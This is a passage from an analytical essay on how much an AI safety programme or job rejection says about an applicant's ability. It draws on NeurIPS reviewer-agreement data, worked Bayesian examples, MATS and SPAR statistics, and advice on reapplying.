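None of these studies separates noise from other reasons predictions fail. The simplest way to do that is to have two groups of evaluators judge the same work independently. Unlike the 60-person exercise in Chan's essay, this doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and the work doesn't change between the two judgements.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice. In 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Organisers had run a smaller version in 2014, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives the counts.

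| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but only by about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Different reviewers would have rejected about half the accepted papers, so Chan's example of a manuscript that got scores of 3, 5 and 9 is less unusual than it looks. Assuming four reviewers per committee, Huang calculates from the 2021 results that two reviewers' scores would correlate at only about 0.26. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports similarly weak agreement across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers agreed on which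 of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rejections were more stable than acceptances. Excluding 118 papers that their authors withdrew, the two committees of 2021 together issued 1,127 rejections. The other committee accepted the paper in 203 of those cases (18%). A rejected author may therefore have been unlucky, but the other committee would most likely have rejected the paper too.

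The difference grows as places become scarcer. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary. The 2021 committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 5%, which is close to the share of applicants who got MATS offers in summer 2026. Only about 30% of the papers accepted by one committee would also be accepted by the other, so acceptance would be largely a matter of luck. The second committee would still reject about 96% of the papers that the first one rejected.

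Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Seven years later, the 2014 organisers found that reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Range restriction may explain part of this, since the accepted papers had all scored well, but the finding resembles the MATS analyst's view that selection works best at the bottom of the applicant pool.

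Papers are an imperfect stand-in for applicants. A NeurIPS submission is a finished piece of work that several specialists are supposed to read closely, and its authors can answer criticism. A fellowship application contains much less information, and often a single mentor decides, so the judgements should be noisier. But applicants to an open programme probably vary more in ability than submissions to a top conference vary in quality, which makes them easier to tell apart. Streams also need different skills, and an applicant, unlike a paper, may improve between judgements.

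## What a rejected applicant should conclude and do

According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, the program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage, he added. MATS now quotes prospective applicants a range of 4% to 7%.

### How far one rejection should move someone

A rejection from a programme this selective should only slightly lower an applicant's estimate of their own ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2,200 people apply for 120 places, about as many as in summer 2026, and that 440 of them (20%) would do well. Selection is decent but imperfect, and 80 of the 120 offers go to people who would do well. The programme then rejects 2,080 people, of whom 360 would have done well. For an applicant who knows nothing else about themselves, a rejection lowers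 the chance that they would have done well from 20% to 360/2,080, or about 17%.

A perfect selector would give all 120 offers to people who would do well and still reject 320 others who would have, so a rejected applicant would have about a 15% chance of being one of them. Under a lottery that chance would be 20%, a difference of less than five percentage points. Chan's essay emphasizes how little evaluators see, but when places are this scarce, a rejection would be weak evidence even if they saw everything. An offer is much stronger evidence, and in the example it raises the chance from 20% to 67%.

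At the 2022 acceptance rate, the same 2,200 people would have competed for about 730 places. A perfect selector would then have had room for all 440 able applicants, so a rejection would have shown conclusively that an applicant was not able. Rejections from MATS have probably become weaker evidence of this as competition has grown, unless the share of able applicants has fallen about as fast as the acceptance rate.

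### Why the stage matters

Few programmes select applicants in a single step. Suppose the same applicants first go through a screen that passes 90% of able applicants and 40% of the rest, and the programme then makes the same 120 offers.

| Result | Would do well | Would not | Chance of being able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the early screen | 44 | 1,056 | 4% |
| Passed the screen, no offer | 316 | 664 | 32% |
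| Received an offer | 80 | 40 | 67% |

The earlier figure of 17% averages over everyone without an offer, so applicants who know which stage they failed shouldn't use it. Failing the screen cuts the chance from 20% to 4%. Someone who passed the screen but didn't get an offer should be more confident than before they applied. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* likewise treats an interview invitation as a meaningful signal, because anyone who gets one has passed the biggest CV filters.

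The 4% figure assumes an accurate screen. If the screen passed 70% of able applicants and 45% of the rest, a rejected applicant would still have a 12% chance of being able. Evaluators disagree about how accurate screening is. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a hiring manager at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, at first told people rejected without an interview that they clearly weren't there yet and should probably build skills for six months or so. A MATS mentor objected that CV screening was very noisy. The mentor had learned far more from a ten-hour work task and had accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper. The hiring manager then changed the wording to "You might not be there yet".

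Some screens are quick. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 2026 interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. It reports review times ranging from 30 seconds per CV to about five minutes per candidate. A rejection after a long work test deserves more weight than one after a quick screen. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, usually sets a paid test straight after the CV screen and grades it without knowing who took it. Its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, says in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) that a good test result is often more informative to the organisation than an impressive CV or a strong interview.

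An applicant's chance of being able before the rejection also matters. If it was 50%, perhaps because they had already finished a good project, it would fall to 46% after a rejection at an unknown stage and to 14% after failing the accurate screen.

### When rejections pile up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, extends the example to several rejections. It works with odds, meaning the chance that someone is able divided by the chance that they aren't. The programme rejects 82% of able applicants and 98% of the others, so each rejection changes the odds as follows:

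new odds = old odds × 0.82/0.98 ≈ old odds × 0.84

A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Five rejections lower the odds to about 0.10, or a chance of about 9%. That is a serious reduction, although an able applicant would fail five such rounds in a row 37% of the time.

The calculation treats the five decisions as independent, which they rarely are. If one badly written CV caused all five rejections, the last four add almost nothing to the first, and the chance stays near 17%. The applicant then has less reason to doubt their ability, though a sixth application with the same CV is more likely to fail. Five rejections from different kinds of test, such as a coding task, a research proposal and several interviews, are closer to independent and should worry the applicant more.

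SPAR, a part-time remote programme that matches newcomers with mentors, reports in its *Advice for applying* that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Success rates therefore rose more slowly than the number of applications. If each of a person's applications had the same independent chance, that chance was between 7% and 13% for people who sent one or two, and between about 4% and 6.5% for those who sent six to ten. People who sent more may have spent less time on each application or added projects that suited them less. Applicants also chose how many to send, so the figures don't show what would happen if a particular person sent more.

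Where someone applies may matter as much as how often they apply. That term, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five.

### What programmes and reviewers tell applicants

MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, saying that an earlier application doesn't count against them and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. For its summer 2026 round, MATS (2026) also encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet all its criteria. This is sensible advice for people who underrate themselves, but the programme gets more candidates to choose from while applicants bear most of the burden.

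SPAR goes further, telling applicants that "Rejection isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety". It explains that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, look for specific skills, and each decide differently. Taken literally, the reassurance is too strong, because if mentors choose even slightly better than chance, a rejection should slightly lower an applicant's estimate of their potential. SPAR itself adds that a rejection sometimes means the person needs more skills before reapplying.

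*The Application is not the Applicant*, an older essay by someone who had reviewed applications, explains why reviewers tolerate false negatives, the rejection of people who would have done well. A bad hire causes visible trouble, but an organisation usually notices no harm from turning away a good candidate. Reviewers therefore aim for high precision, meaning that most of the people they accept are good, and care less about recall, the share of good people they accept. In the worked example, precision is 67% and recall only 18%. Reviewers also have too little time, so early on they look for reasons to reject.

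After one hiring round, the essay reviewer's team offered to talk with everyone who hadn't reached the interview stage, and found some who would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. The reviewer had found underwhelming applications far more common than exaggerated ones, but that may have changed. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described CVs matched so precisely to the job description that they couldn't be authentic, and candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Honest applicants now compete with these CVs, which is another reason for them to show finished work.

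The Apollo Research manager had more faith in selection. As an applicant in 2022, the manager reached the final stages at several organisations but received no offers. After learning who got the jobs, the manager thought each organisation had chosen correctly. The manager became more confident in this view after conducting some 70 to 100 interviews and finding that expertise was hard to fake for an hour. But interviewers rarely see how the people they reject would have performed. The manager also accepted that a candidate among the five best for a job would still probably be rejected.

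A shortage of places doesn't explain every rejection. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. It had also just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Zealley says that Coefficient Giving would sometimes rather lose a candidate who lacks the time for its process than hire without good information. When an employer rejects a candidate and leaves the post empty, it either thought the candidate fell short of its bar for that job or was too unsure to take the risk. Grantmaking also needs different skills from research, so a rejection from a grantmaking job is weaker evidence about someone's future as a researcher.

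Commenters on the post were unhappy about the appeal for applicants. One had stopped urging suitable friends to answer such appeals, because organisations pleaded for people and then rejected thousands. Another asked why employers encouraged doubtful candidates to spend hours on applications they would never seriously consider. On the hiring side, one organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and a hiring manager elsewhere regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked immediately qualified to advance.

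### Rejection letters

Most applicants have only the rejection email to go on. In 2026, a rejected applicant collected rejection letters from about 20 AI safety organisations, added several more in September, and used Claude to look for patterns. Nearly all the letters advised people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and many suggested sharing work publicly.

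The collector sorted rejected people into near misses, people who need more skills, people in the wrong track, and long shots who might not fit even with more training. The advice to reapply suits near misses best. Someone who applied for a technical fellowship but belongs in policy would do better to apply elsewhere, and someone who lacks a skill needs to learn it first. A person who has already finished every BlueDot course gets no help from a letter recommending them.

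A few organisations separate these groups. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for overqualified people and for those who chose the wrong stream. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached its third stage received long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. The letters came from the collector's contacts and from organisations willing to share them, and nobody has measured whether better letters lead to better second applications. The four groups are still useful because applicants can try to work out which one they belong to.

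Warm words in a rejection letter are poor evidence that an applicant was a near miss. The collector later published two templates, one for near misses and one for long shots. Even the one for long shots says that the programme had many more strong applicants than places and that the decision isn't a judgement of the recipient's potential. An invitation that goes only to the top tenth is better evidence, because a sentence sent to every rejected applicant doesn't distinguish between them. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow whom several other programmes had rejected proposes that a programme claiming to be impressed should prove its sincerity by writing the person a reference that names their strengths, their weaknesses and the reason for the rejection.

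### Do people who reapply do better?

*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the unsigned analysis of MATS applications, partly tests the advice to reapply by comparing returning and first-time applicants in the summer 2026 round.

| | Returning applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Share that a stream ranked | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| In the last stage of the empirical track | 278 | 513 |
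| Share of these that a stream ranked | 25.9% | 14.6% |

Returning applicants succeeded at 2.4 times the rate of the full pool overall and 1.8 times its rate in the last empirical stage. The table doesn't support the analyst's conclusion that most of their advantage came from clearing the earlier stages and that streams didn't see the two groups very differently. The ratio is smaller in the last stage, but the gap grows from 9.0 to 11.3 percentage points. Returning applicants were also about 1.6 times as likely to reach that stage, which is a smaller advantage than they had within it. The comparison is rough because the full pool includes people who applied only to other tracks.

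By the last stage, the two groups had almost the same average composite score, 2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers, so streams must have favoured something the composite mostly didn't measure. Returning applicants may have written better answers to the streams' questions or chosen streams that suited them better, but the records don't show which.

The records also don't show that reapplying caused any of the difference. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply than those who were far off. Others will have gained experience in between, and all returning applicants have had practice with the form. Applicants reported only whether they had applied before, so the analyst couldn't tell which round they had applied to or how far they had got. The figures do make it unlikely that MATS counts an earlier rejection heavily against people, but about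 85% of returning applicants went unranked again.

### Choosing what to do next

Before drawing any conclusion, it is worth working out which stage the rejection came at, which is usually easy from the programme's emails. The reason for the rejection is harder to find. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* states that the company can't give feedback on CVs or interviews, and seven people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* called the lack of useful feedback a major problem. The MATS mentor who distrusted CV screening suggests that people who keep failing at that stage show their application to a friend, ideally one who has hired in the field. Guides written for reviewers can also help, because they show what a hurried reader looks for.

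An applicant with a specific doubt can look for evidence on it. Failing a coding test is a reason to practise and take another, but it is weak evidence about the quality of someone's ideas. For a thin research record, the Apollo Research manager recommends a project close to the work the person wants to do. The manager imagines two candidates for a job studying the inner workings of neural networks, both with good ideas and a decent background in machine learning. One has also spent three months on a relevant project and published the code, so an employer can judge that person's skill, motivation and ability to finish far more accurately.

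Trying a project can also confirm the doubt. Several times, the manager felt sure of a research direction, started work, and soon found it unpleasant or too difficult to contribute to. That experience is better evidence for changing course than a form rejection. Some applications provide the same kind of test. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a call for applicants to one mentor's stream, asks for a small piece of original research and reports that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career.

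Whether to wait before reapplying depends on the likely reason for the rejection. Anthropic asks people to wait 12 months unless their experience or skills have materially changed, which is a reasonable default after rejection at an early stage. MATS lets people who applied in earlier 2026 rounds pre-fill the form, which saves time but also makes it easy to send the same weak application again. Someone who reached the last stage has less reason to wait, since new mentors or a smaller applicant pool might be enough to get them accepted.

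Applying also takes time that could go into a project. The applicant who got into the OpenAI stream for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours on their MATS application: about 2 on the first form, 4 on tests, 20 to 25 on answers for streams and 10 preparing for the interview. They thought 24 hours would be enough for most similar people. Most of this work comes after the first stage, so applicants rejected early lose only a few hours, and those who spend more do so once their odds have improved. Applying is harder for people with jobs, because programmes often set their deadlines for the same weekend.

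Before applying anywhere, the Apollo Research manager chose independent research as a fallback, dropped every organisation that seemed less attractive, and estimated a 5% to 20% chance of an offer from each of the remaining five or six. Together these came to about a 50% chance of at least one offer, so the manager planned the fallback in much more detail.
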